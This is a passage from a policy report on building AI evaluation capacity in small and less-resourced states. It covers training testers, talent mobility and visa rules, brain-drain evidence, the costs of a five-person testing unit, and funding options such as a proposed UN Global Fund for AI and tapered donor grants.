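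| Weeks 2–12 | Evaluation of the chatbot under supervision | Scored replies and a two-page finding |
| Months 4–9 | A second system, with help by video call | A second finding |
| Month 12 | Follow-up visit | A test that she has run alone |

An intensive course could replace the first seminar if the tester has a technical background. Participants in a nine-day course in Singapore in September 2025 were expected to read three chapters of an AI safety textbook beforehand, according to one participant's account, *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*.

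Once a tester can work alone, she can train the next person, and the country stops depending on foreign courses. Large programmes often have trainees teach much sooner. AI Singapore describes a scheme across Southeast Asia in which "Master Trainers" receive 20 hours of training and then teach a 12-hour course to at least 120 people within ten months. At that minimum, 2,000 trainers would reach 240,000 people, less than a third of the 800,000 the scheme wants to engage. A trainer who is a few hours ahead of the class may be good enough for basic AI literacy, but most of the difficulty in testing lies in judgements that a beginner hasn't yet had to make. A tester should therefore complete at least two evaluations before she teaches anyone else.

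A year after the course, someone should ask every trainee, including those who dropped out, whether they still have the job, what they have tested and whether the testing changed a decision. For seven trainees, this takes an afternoon on the phone. The organiser should set aside money for the calls at the start, because the project will usually have closed by the time they are made. The Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a fellowship in which 20 British civil servants worked on projects with academic mentors. It promises continued work with alumni as their projects develop, which would make such calls easy and give alumni someone to ask when a project goes wrong.

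### Whether everyone should come before the specialists

There is a good argument against focusing so heavily on a few testers. Two people can examine a handful of systems a year, but they can't watch thousands of civil servants who paste patients' records into a chatbot on their phones. Only better habits among users will stop that. In a survey of Bhutan's civil service, 27.1 percent of staff used AI frequently and 40.6 percent occasionally, according to The Star's *AI skills gap in Bhutan’s civil service shows urgent training need* (2025). The newspaper also reports that 67.7 percent use such tools without formal training. That is the sum of the two groups, so either none of the users has had formal training or the report has merged two different results. About 98 percent of respondents wanted practical training.

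Officials elsewhere seem to be in a similar position. Apolitical (2025) found that 92 percent of the public servants who introduce AI into their organisations were experimenting with it, but only 37 percent had a learning plan. The respondents chose to take an online readiness check, so they are probably keener than average.

Literacy courses prevent some harm at a low price. Training 3,000 health workers at $5 each would cost $15,000, less than the cost of one Cape Town fellow. The staff time is worth more, since a two-hour course would take up 6,000 hours of work, or more than three years of one person's time. The course can still be worthwhile if it covers when to distrust the chatbot and what never to type into it. Google's charity funds both Apolitical's programme and the Southeast Asian scheme, and a company that sells AI gains from confident users, so a ministry should check that the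 course teaches when not to use AI.

Even a well-informed nurse sees only one strange answer at a time. She can't tell whether it happens once in 20 conversations or once in 20,000, and she can't make the vendor fix it. In *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, Praachi Kumar, a researcher at the United Nations University, calls AI literacy "a principal goal" but considers the gap among policymakers the most crucial, partly because informed policymakers have to arrange the literacy courses. Kumar also teaches a course for officials, advertised under the article, and so has an interest in ranking policymakers first. The ranking still seems right for a country with no testers, but a country with ten testers and untrained hospital staff should probably spend its next dollar on training the staff.

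The regulator's first tester can also make the mass course much better. A foreign course can warn nurses only in general terms that chatbots make mistakes, but after one evaluation the tester can spend the hour teaching them to spot wrong answers, using ten that their own chatbot gave in their own language. The nurses will also need somewhere to report any wrong answers they see later, and the regulator must fill at least one of its posts before anyone can read those reports.

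## Arranging talent mobility so that the home country gains

After a tester has examined two or three of her own country's systems, she has learned most of what she can learn at home. In a year at a foreign AI safety institute, she would learn how more experienced people design tests and meet colleagues she could call when a result looks odd. Foreign employers would also see how good she is. The small state's medicines regulator has only two testers, so if one stays abroad, it loses half its capacity. The terms on which people leave greatly affect that risk, and a country can negotiate many of them in advance.

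### The instruments

Individual schemes vary, but these are typical terms:

| Instrument | Who usually pays | Usual length | What ties the person to the home institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visa | The foreign employer | Three years or more | Nothing |
| Study visa | The student, a university or a scholarship fund | One to six years | Nothing, unless the scholarship has a return condition |
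| Secondment | The home employer pays the salary; the host or a donor covers extra costs | Three to twelve months | Her employment contract, which continues |
| Visiting fellowship | The host or a charity | A few weeks to a year | Leave of absence, if her employer grants it |
| Return grant | The home government or a donor | One payment, or two to three years of support | The grant stops if she leaves |
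| Remote post | The foreign employer | Open-ended | Nothing, though she still lives in the country |
| Joint appointment | Both employers | Two to five years | A contract for part of her week |

A work visa benefits the home institution least. The foreign employer usually applies for it, and the right to stay often depends on keeping the job. A regulator whose tester leaves on a work visa gains nothing unless she chooses to return or advises her old colleagues in her spare time.

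A study visa fits the regulator's needs better, because a master's degree has an end date. But graduates can often stay on to work. In April 2026, US rules still allowed up to 36 months of work after a degree, according to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from a European think tank. In that time, graduates could marry or get used to the salary, which could make them less likely to return home.

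A secondment probably suits the regulator best, since the tester remains its employee. The usual problems are money and access. A good salary at home won't cover the rent in London, so someone has to top it up. The host may also keep foreign staff away from its most sensitive tests, which could leave her summarising papers for six months. The two institutions should agree in writing on what she will work on and who will do her job while she is away.

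The foreign institute can also second a tester to the regulator for six months. No local specialist then has to leave, the small state issues the visa itself, and both of the state's testers learn on their own cases. But experienced testers are scarce everywhere, so an institute may be slower to lend one than to host a visitor.

Visiting fellowships resemble secondments, but the host chooses the fellow and usually the topic. Visas are a particular problem for short visits because the application can take longer than the visit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that visa restrictions and costs often keep qualified researchers from poorer countries away from major conferences.

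A return grant helps someone abroad come home, for example by paying for the move, equipment or a few years of higher salary. It is easy to target, since the government pays only for people it wants back. However, colleagues who never left may resent earning less than the returner.

Remote jobs with foreign companies keep specialists in the country but not at the regulator. The Indian state of Karnataka advertises a median software salary of $12,000, compared with $131,450 in the United States, according to Interface, so a foreign company can pay several times the local rate and still save money. A joint appointment lets the regulator benefit from the same pay gap. A tester might work three days a week for the regulator and two for a foreign institute, whose higher pay lets her afford to stay. This fails if both employers expect her full attention. The second employer must also never be a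 company whose products she tests.

### Which agreements contain a mobility clause

The UN texts, summit offers and national offers compared earlier contain almost nothing on mobility. However, in December 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed that the New Delhi summit promote a "skills and mobility coalition" for specialised training and certification.

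Agreements between two governments are a more natural place for such clauses, and some include them. When the United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024, they said their institutes would explore staff exchanges. The following month, the United Kingdom and Canada announced a partnership that was to open secondment routes between them. Neither agreement required anyone to send or receive a particular number of people, and all three countries already had experienced testers. A less-resourced country could nevertheless cite the wording as a precedent when asking one of them for a secondment.

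Trade agreements can also cover mobility. The EU and India concluded a free trade agreement in January 2026 with a companion framework on migration and mobility. Interface describes it as creating legal pathways for Indian professionals in 17 service sectors, including IT and research. Once in force, this would be much firmer than a promise to explore exchanges. But legal pathways don't fund people's training or give them a job to return to, and these aren't specific to AI safety.

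### Visa policy in late 2026

A mobility clause does little if the person can't get a visa, and US visa policy has been changing every few months. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, describes what followed. The immigration agency explained in October that the fee applied only to new petitions for people outside the country. (Interface's brief says it also covered extensions, which conflicts with this guidance.) A court in Washington upheld the fee in December, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. The president extended it for another year on 18 September, and a different judge blocked it 12 days later. By late November the government had suspended the fee while the court cases continued.

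The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a replacement charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the visa's annual cap. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so the charge wouldn't apply if one of them hired the tester. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law limits such fees to the cost of running the system.

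Rules announced in July 2026 limit US visas for students and exchange visitors to four years, according to *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026). That is long enough for a secondment or a master's degree, but many American doctorates take longer.

China has moved in the opposite direction. Its K visa, for young people in science and technology, doesn't require an employer or an invitation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*. Applicants must meet conditions on age, education and work experience. The visa covers academic exchange, entrepreneurship and business activities, but before its launch in October 2025, the immigration firm Fragomen warned that it wasn't clear which kinds of work, if any, the visa would allow. A tester with a job offer from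 a Chinese institute should therefore get a written answer from the consulate on whether the visa allows that job before she resigns from her current one.

China's new visa and generous grants haven't made it a popular destination for American researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States had 30 Chinese AI researchers for every one who had moved the other way. The ratio is weak evidence about whether testers from Africa or the Pacific would move to China, since they may have fewer offers.

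The regulator doesn't need an H-1B visa for a six-month secondment, so the dispute over the H-1B fee matters mostly for people who plan to stay. Still, the fee's legal status changed three times between June and September 2026. An agreement that depends on one country's visas could fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would be sensible to arrange a second host in another country.

### Where AI researchers train and work

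Most AI specialists take their first degree at home and move later, so the home country often pays for much of their education. Interface uses the country where a person earned their degree as a stand-in for their origin. On that measure, people trained in India made up more than 16 percent of the global AI workforce in September 2025, though the data largely leave out China. Their share was growing in most major destinations. Between April 2024 and September 2025, it rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent in the United States, from 21.9 to 29.8 percent in Ireland and from 28.2 to 33.4 percent in the United Arab Emirates.

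Stanford University's AI Index counts only people who have written AI papers or patents. India had 50,460 of them in 2025, second to the United States with 220,520, but it also had the largest net outflow of any country, according to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026).

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the same index, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. When one rich country makes entry harder, many of the people seem to go to another instead of going home. Interface reports that Indian student arrivals in the United States fell by 46 percent in a year, while Indian enrolment in Germany rose by nearly 20 percent.

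Figures for Africa and Latin America are rougher. Liu and Khurana, in *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, used LinkedIn profiles to compare how many highly skilled workers left each country in 2022 with how many arrived:

| Region | Three to four leave for each arrival | Two to three leave for each arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria | Morocco, South Africa |
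| South Asia | Bangladesh | India, Pakistan |
| Latin America | — | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia |

These figures cover skilled workers in general, not only AI researchers, and people who want a foreign job are probably more likely to have a LinkedIn profile. The ratio also doesn't show how large the loss is. Nigeria could have the same ratio whether 300 people left or 30,000.

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that African data scientists and academics often go to Europe or North America for better research facilities, stable funding and higher pay. A good post at home could change at least two of these conditions, but a visa scheme can't change any of them.

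### Does emigration drain skills or build them?

The case against sending people abroad is that the home country pays to educate a specialist, another country gets her work, and the people she would have trained miss out on her teaching. About a third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated, and 91 percent of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad, according to *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025).

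Counting departures doesn't show how many skilled people a country would have had if nobody could emigrate. If a degree can lead to a foreign job, more people may study for it, and most of them may stay. Emigrants also send money home, which can pay for other people's education, and some return with new skills. Batista and colleagues focused on studies that can separate cause from coincidence, for example by comparing similar groups before and after a change in visa rules. They conclude that the chance to emigrate often increases the number of skilled people in the home country.

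Their best example is *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2024), which examined what happened in the Philippines when the United States first increased and then cut its visas for foreign nurses. Filipinos had no control over this policy, and areas with stronger migrant links to the United States were more exposed to it, so any effect on nursing enrolment should have been largest in those areas. Using records of all migrant departures and data on colleges, the study found that nursing enrolment and graduation rose substantially when visas increased. For each nurse who left, nine additional nurses were licensed.

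The national totals give a lower ratio than that estimate. Between 2000 and 2006, 26,835 nurses left for the United States and 113,775 new nurses got licences, or about four for each departure. One would expect a higher ratio from the totals than from the study, because they include people who would have become nurses anyway. The most likely explanation is that students who enrolled near the end of the boom got their licences after 2006.

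However, pass rates in the licensing exam fell, so the average new candidate was weaker. Abarcar and Theoharides also found that the new nurses had switched from other subjects, but they graduated at higher rates, so the country still had more graduates overall.

The evidence on computing is similar. After the United States relaxed its H-1B cap, more Indians learned computer science. When Indian workers' earnings in the United States rose by 10 percent because of migration, IT employment in India rose by 5.8 percent. But when workers with degrees left the newer EU countries in Eastern Europe, productivity there fell by 6 percent before firms adjusted.

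### Would this work for a handful of testers?

The nurse result probably doesn't carry over to AI testing in a small state. It depended on thousands of visas, which made nursing a sensible choice for a teenager. Two fellowships a year at a foreign institute won't persuade many people to choose a relevant degree. The Philippines also had private colleges that could add nursing programmes quickly, whereas a small state may have nobody who can teach AI evaluation. Theoharides herself warned in a World Bank blog post that the findings may not apply to the least developed countries, whose colleges may be unable to expand. Batista and colleagues note that most of the research concerns large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines.

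The fall in pass rates is also more worrying for AI testing than for nursing. A weak nursing graduate fails the exam and doesn't get a licence, but most countries have no comparable exam for AI testers. If a surge in students led to poor courses, an employer might not notice until a badly trained graduate had approved a dangerous chatbot.

The size of the staff also matters. Across 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses didn't substantially reduce the number at home, according to one study in the review. That average is reassuring for a health service with thousands of nurses, but the regulator can't rely on it, because a single resignation would remove half of its testers.

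Return migration is more promising because it can work with very few people. When an African scientist who trained in the United States returned, colleagues who had never left published 12 percent more, apparently because they had better access to knowledge and contacts. Publishing papers is different from evaluating AI systems, but a returning tester could plausibly help her office in the same way, by passing on methods and the names of people willing to help. A country with only a few specialists should therefore plan its scheme around people coming back and treat any new students as an additional benefit.

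### A model of the home staff

A simple sum shows whether a scheme leaves the country with more testers:

change in home staff = people newly trained because of the scheme − leavers + returners

Suppose a somewhat larger country sends four testers abroad. Two come back, and three people at home train as testers because of the scheme. The country gains one tester:

3 − 4 + 2 = 1

If nobody returns and nobody new trains, it loses four:

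0 − 4 + 0 = −4

Only changes that happen because of the scheme count as its gains or losses. A student who would have taken the course anyway doesn't count as newly trained, and a tester who was about to emigrate anyway doesn't count as a leaver. A scheme for people who already have foreign offers may therefore cause fewer departures than it seems to.

How many people need to return depends on how many new people the scheme attracts. If it attracts nine new trainees for each person who leaves, as happened with the nurses, the country gains even if nobody returns. If it attracts only one new tester for every four who leave, three of the four must return for the country to break even.

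The sum also hides the wait. In the first example, suppose that the four leave at the start of year 1, the new trainees start work a year later, and the two returners arrive a year after that:

| Year | Event | Testers compared with no scheme | Running total, in years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four leave | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | Three trainees start work | −1 | −5 |
| 3 | Two return | +1 | −4 |
| 4 | None | +1 | −3 |
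| 5 | None | +1 | −2 |
| 6 | None | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | None | +1 | 0 |

Although the scheme "gains one", the country therefore needs seven years to recover the work it lost, assuming nobody else resigns. The wait could be shorter if the returners work better than they did before, but results will probably not come before the next election.

Under the model, a regulator with two testers does better when absences are short and only one person is away at a time. Borrowing a foreign tester also helps under the model, because no one leaves and anyone the visitor trains is a gain.

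### Ways to share the gain

The economist Michael Clemens has proposed a way for the home country to gain even if nobody returns. In his Global Skill Partnerships, the destination country pays to train people in their home country before anyone moves. Some trainees then take jobs in the destination country and the others work at home. Training usually costs less in the poorer country, so the destination gets skilled workers for less than it would pay to train them itself.

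For example, a foreign safety institute might pay a local university to train six testers. If two move to the institute and four stay, the model gives 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. Belgium and Morocco have tried something similar, training some young computing specialists for jobs in Flanders and others for jobs in Morocco.

This arrangement looks the fairest, but it is difficult to organise for AI testing. A course for six students needs a teacher and costs nearly as much to set up as one for 60. The institute may be unable to hire foreigners for sensitive work, and the four who stay also need testing jobs. A group of neighbouring countries with a shared course would have a better chance of making it work than one small state.

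Return conditions are simpler. The funder pays for the training, and the person promises to go home for a fixed period or repay the cost. The US Fulbright programme has a return condition, and Batista and colleagues report that returning fellows' work was cited 90 percent more in their home countries than a comparison group's. Citations measure academic influence, but this is at least evidence that people required to return can still be useful.

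The drawbacks of a return condition fall mainly on the individual. Migrants often more than double their incomes, so having to return can cost a tester far more than her training was worth. By then she may have a partner abroad, or good reasons to fear her own government. An employer who knows that she can't resign has less reason to treat her well. Batista and colleagues note that returners who lack local work experience can also struggle to find a job. She may end up in one that satisfies the condition but doesn't involve testing AI, such as two years in a ministry's press office.

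A fairer condition would also bind the regulator, as the tester's employer. The regulator could promise her a testing post at a stated grade, and her obligation would lapse if the post wasn't ready within three months of her return. The sum she owes could shrink with each month she works, and anyone in danger could be exempt. A foreign employer that wanted her sooner could pay off the rest, and the regulator could use the money to train her replacement.

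Funded posts at home deal more directly with the reasons people leave, and they benefit testers who never went abroad. There is some evidence that they also encourage return. Malaysia offers skilled emigrants who come home a flat 15 percent income tax rate for five years. In 2016, Ximena Del Carpio and colleagues found that acceptance into the scheme raised the chance of return by about 40 percent for applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no significant effect on those without one. Most applicants were far better paid than a government tester, so the size of the effect won't carry over to testers, but a return grant without a job is likely to waste money anywhere.

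A post needs salary funding for longer than most donors' projects last. Even a good salary won't match London pay or keep a tester who wants to work on frontier models. The regulator can compete by offering what a large foreign institute often can't, such as responsibility for a whole evaluation and a real chance of changing a minister's decision.

This regulator would probably do best to borrow a tester in the first year, then send one local tester on a six-month secondment. Her post would be held open, and a modest return condition would bind both her and her employer. If neighbouring countries later agree on a shared course, a Global Skill Partnership could pay for it.

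Some people will stay abroad anyway, but they can still help. Batista and colleagues note that knowledge can travel through networks of emigrants without anyone moving home. A former colleague at a foreign institute could review the regulator's next set of test questions, or explain over the phone why a new model keeps failing in the local language. She is more likely to help if the regulator hasn't pursued her for her training costs.

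## Paying for staff, computing power and upkeep

A tester who comes home from a secondment needs a salary for years afterwards, and donors would much rather fund courses or equipment than salaries. Suppose the small state wants to test more than its health chatbot and sets up a national unit of five people: a head, three testers and an engineer who also looks after the test data. They do eight evaluations a year, including repeat tests.

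### What a five-person unit costs

Only two of the prices in this estimate are published: the $12,000 median software salary in the Indian state of Karnataka and the $20,500 cost of a research fellowship in Cape Town. The other prices and all the quantities are assumptions, which a finance ministry should replace with local figures. The host institution provides the office, the laptops and legal advice.

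| Item | How the figure is reached | Each of years 1–2 | Each of years 3–5 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Head at $36,000 and four staff at $24,000 (twice the Karnataka median), plus 25% in employer's costs | $165,000 | $165,000 | $825,000 |
| Computing power | 2,000 hours of rented GPU time at $3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Model access | $100 per evaluation, multiplied by ten to cover AI agents and repeat runs | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
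| Reviewers | 136 hours per evaluation at $25 | $27,200 | $27,200 | $136,000 |
| Local test data | Sets of 680 questions, at one hour of expert time ($25) per question; four new sets a year, then yearly revision of a quarter of all the questions | $68,000 | $34,000 | $238,000 |
| Tool upkeep | 20 days of a contractor's time at $300, plus $4,000 for storage and backups | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
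| Training | Two places a year, then one, at the Cape Town price | $41,000 | $20,500 | $143,500 |
| **Total** | | **$325,200** | **$270,700** | **$1,462,500** |

About 82 percent of the money pays for people's time, as staff, reviewers or question writers. Computing power and model access together make up less than 5 percent, so a company that donates credits helps with one of the unit's smallest costs. Doubling salaries would add $825,000 over five years, compared with $30,000 for doubling the price of GPU time. Salaries could realistically be twice as high in a small island state where living costs are high.

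If a donor pays for everything for two years and then leaves, the government has to pay $270,700 a year from year 3. This yearly bill is only 17 percent lower than before, because most of the costs recur every year. Over the remaining three years the government pays $812,100, which is more than the whole grant.

A finance ministry that can't fund the full amount will probably cut training and the revision of test data, because neither cut eliminates a job. This would save $54,500 a year, and the unit would still look fully staffed. But it would be testing new chatbots with outdated questions, and it couldn't train a replacement when someone resigned.

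### The proposed Global Fund

One proposed source of money is a Global Fund for AI, which Guterres set out in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025). It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, and the Fund would concentrate on tier 0, where expertise is minimal, internet connections are unreliable and most countries have no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, it would help a group of these countries reach tier 1, which usually means having a strategy, basic computing power and a small pool of AI professionals.

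The Fund would pay for a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the reuse of existing models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. Testing isn't a separate item. Guterres expects the minimum capacity to help regulators write better rules, so a country could probably apply for a testing unit under skills or data, but it would have to justify the request itself.

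The Fund could easily afford such units. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. At the prices above, five-person units in all 92 would together cost about $135 million over five years, or 4.5 percent of a $3 billion fund.

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily, with development banks as partners. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites as a precedent an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments that adopted that charge made it compulsory, whereas a platform could stop donating if its earnings fell.

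A steering committee of donors, recipients, UN agencies and other groups would guide the Fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess the investments, and smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group. Contributions and decisions would be public, but financial reporting would cover only the Fund's overall spending, so outsiders might struggle to work out how much had gone to testing.

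Progress on the Fund has been slow. After submitting the report, Guterres promised in a United Nations speech to begin consultations soon. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he asked for $3 billion, according to eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. He was later still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November, allAfrica described the Fund as something he "has proposed" and mentioned no pledges. There appears to have been no public pledge by early December 2026, though a government may have made an offer in private. A finance ministry shouldn't budget for any of this money yet.

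The United Nations report also mentions a planned $60 billion fund for Africa and €200 billion of European investment, but warns that several recent announcements don't make clear where the money will come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent initiatives.

### Shared pools of computing power

At the Bridgetown summit, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's report on the proposal doesn't specify who would own the GPUs or how countries would share time on them.

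The quickest arrangement is for one government to buy and host the computers, but its neighbours depend on its goodwill and its electricity supply. A company could lend the computers instead, but it could later take them back. Joint ownership is slower to set up but gives every member a say. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, suggests a shared global facility modelled on CERN, whose member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each.

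Operators of shared scientific computers often allocate time through periodic calls for proposals, which experts rank. This works for research projects but would be too slow for testers who need to recheck a chatbot soon after its vendor changes it. A computing pool for testers needs to reserve some hours for use at a few days' notice.

The five-person unit's 2,000 GPU hours a year are less than a quarter of what a single GPU can supply, although the unit may need eight GPUs at once for short periods to run a large open-weight model. Ten such national units would use less than 4 percent of the roughly 560,000 hours a year available from a pool of 64 GPUs. By contrast, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than 15,000 times the testing unit's yearly need.

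Testing therefore can't justify building a regional pool. Renting the same 20,000 hours for ten countries would cost $60,000 a year at the assumed price. A pool may still be worthwhile for universities and companies that adapt models to local languages, and if one is being built anyway, testers should ask for their reserved hours. But governments need money for salaries more than they need a share of a pool.

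### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched AI 10 Billion in Nairobi in February 2026. Its target is $1 billion a year for ten years. The two organizations hope this will contribute to 25 million jobs and help add as much as $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. According to UNDP (2026), the initiative will begin in five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. The October announcement doesn't name the first five.

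It doesn't give an amount committed so far either. The partners describe their role as "orchestrating" the $1 billion a year, because they think governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital but lack a shared focus. In each country, the partners will look for ways to raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring investors together. The $10 billion is therefore better understood as a target for directing other people's money than as a fund a ministry can apply to.

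The announcement doesn't set aside any of the money for safety. Its intended results include credit tools for market traders and systems that help staff in local clinics make decisions about patients. Both could do serious harm if they went wrong. If the initiative reached its target and divided the money equally among twenty countries, each would get $50 million a year. One percent of that, $500,000, is nearly twice the yearly cost of the testing unit after its first two years.

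A testing unit would fit poorly into the initiative's process because it earns no revenue, so it will never be "ready for financing" in the way a payments company is. It would be easier to add the cost of independent testing to the budget of every project the partners prepare. The African Development Bank could start with the first five countries, without waiting for the full $10 billion.

### A hub for technical help

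UNCTAD proposes a global AI hub modelled on the Climate Technology Centre and Network. Under the climate model, a country's nominated office requests help, and the centre finds an organisation in its network to provide it. The AI hub would similarly coordinate technical assistance, build capacity and help developing countries obtain technology.

The Global Fund would mainly give a country money, while the hub would mainly give it people's time. The hub's help suits tasks that can be finished, such as designing the first set of medical questions or checking whether a sample is large enough. A very small state might get more from five good requests to the hub than from a large grant it has no staff to manage. However, the hub would do little to cover the unit's salaries, and helping with one request at a time may not leave the country with anyone who can do the next job.

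The climate centre already works on AI. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a voluntary text for the 2026 climate conference, refers to an AI for Climate Action initiative that the centre carries out with the UN climate talks' technology committee. A country could therefore ask the centre now for help checking an AI flood warning system, but it would need the new hub or another donor for help with a health chatbot.

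### When the grant ends

A common criticism of aid is that it arrives in phases and stops before the institution can carry on without it. The costing supports this for a testing unit, because 83 percent of the yearly bill still has to be paid after a two-year grant ends. The proposed Global Fund has the same weakness, since it would be time-limited, with an exit strategy. One of its aims is to make countries more eligible for development finance afterwards, but much of that finance is loans, which a testing unit has no income to repay.

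Domestic budgets are tight too. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, leaving little room for costly AI industrial policies. He sees more promise in better governance and wider adoption of AI. A testing unit costs far less than an industrial policy, but governments still have to fund it from the same tight budgets that cover expenses such as nurses' pay.

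The UN report's main model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Its record complicates the criticism, because more than two decades is not a short phase and many of its programmes would have been impossible without outside money. But long support can also delay the point at which governments fund programmes themselves, and a sudden change is then harder. The fund now has a gap of $5.36 billion, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* describes how shrinking aid is speeding up the handover to national governments, which may push the risk onto African countries. Its editorial calls for clear transition plans and non-negotiable safeguards.

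A donor to the testing unit could avoid a sudden handover by paying 70 percent of the cost in the first year, then 55, 45, 30 and 15 percent over the next four years, instead of the full cost for two years. The total grant would be almost the same, at about $650,000.

| Year | Government pays after a full two-year grant | Government pays with a five-year taper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $98,000 |
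| 2 | $0 | $146,000 |
| 3 | $271,000 | $149,000 |
| 4 | $271,000 | $189,000 |
| 5 | $271,000 | $230,000 |

The taper requires the government to pay nearly $100,000 before the unit has tested anything. Some finance ministries will refuse, which is useful to know before anyone leaves another job to join the unit. If a country truly can't pay, the donor should either promise support for much longer or fund something smaller, such as the two posts at the medicines regulator.

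Some governments can promise money beyond their own budget cycle, although donors often say they can't. Governments have made legally binding pledges of 10 to 20 years to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. The UN report suggests similar bonds for AI. Early money is useful for buying data centres, which the report mentions, but a testing unit needs roughly the same amount every year, so it would benefit more from the binding pledge than from the bond.

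### Who should pay the testers

A foreign government, a foundation or an AI company could cover the unit's costs. All of them may have an interest in the results, but a company's is the most direct. If a developer pays the salaries of the people who test its chatbot, a tester worried about losing that income may pass a borderline failure without being asked to. The funding can also influence which systems the unit chooses to test that year.

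The UN report suggests that companies could offer their services cheaply, without making a profit, in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". Under such an arrangement, a company might supply computing credits to a country, sell it a chatbot and hire its best tester. UNCTAD warns that technology companies often put pressure on governments and have less need to build mutually beneficial relationships with small countries than with large ones. It also notes that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the global cloud market, so free cloud credits are likely to come from a company that also sells AI.

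There is still a decent argument for company funding. Developers profit from the systems and create the need for testing, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers in a poor country pay for all of it. Drug companies already pay fees to the regulators that review their medicines. Those fees have drawn criticism too, but they are set by law, the company owes the same amount whether or not the drug is approved, and it can't choose a more lenient regulator in the same country. A donation to a testing unit usually has none of these protections.

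The five-person unit would need to charge about $34,000 per evaluation after year 2 to cover all its costs. A large vendor could pay that easily, but one offering a free chatbot to a small market might withdraw, and a local start-up might not be able to afford it. The ministry could share the cost by including a smaller fee in each contract and paying the rest from its own budget.

Several companies could also pay into a pooled fund, provided that none can direct its share or withdraw it after a bad result. The proposed Global Fund only partly meets this standard. The report's aim is to avoid "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but donors would sit on the steering committee, and the Fund would be open to private money. Unless the Fund's rules prevent it, a developer could gain a seat by donating.

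Foundations are usually more flexible than governments and can pay for unglamorous things like question writing. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, an endowment of $6.8 million would cover the unit's yearly costs indefinitely. That is a lot for one small state but not for a large foundation. But foundations change priorities, and some of the most active in AI get their money from technology companies or those companies' founders.

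Public funders can also have a stake in the results. A donor government may want its own country's exporters to pass the test, and the local health minister may not want to hear that a chatbot she publicly announced is unsafe. Domestic public funding is still the best choice for salaries, because parliament can protect it in a separate budget line and question the minister if it disappears. Foreign governments and foundations can pay for part of the early salaries and for the first test sets, which the country keeps if those funders leave.

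The unit should accept company money only through fixed fees or a pool with strict rules. It should publish every contribution, including free credits and travel, and pay for its own queries when it tests a contributor's product.

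## Writing a commitment that can be checked, and checking it

A testing unit can hire people only if it knows what help will arrive and when. An outsider can learn from a checkable clause who provides the help, who receives it, what it consists of, how much will be provided, when it is due, who pays, who reports and what happens if the help doesn't come. None of the agreements compared earlier covers all eight points.

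### One clause, redrafted

On AI safety institutes, the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 promises that "we plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", so an institute that shares nothing hasn't broken the promise.

The table's middle column, read from top to bottom, is a checkable version of the part about datasets. It has two invented providers (States A and B) and four less-resourced countries (States C to F).

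| Element | New wording | What it costs the negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides | The AI safety institutes of States A and B | A and B need their finance ministries' approval before they sign, and the other governments can no longer claim credit |
| Verb | shall give | Lawyers have to decide whether the text is now a treaty, which may need a vote in parliament |
| Who receives | the medicines regulators of States C, D, E and F | Every country left off the list wants to be on it |
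| How much | at least 680 questions each | Experts argue over the number, and A and B will treat the minimum as a maximum |
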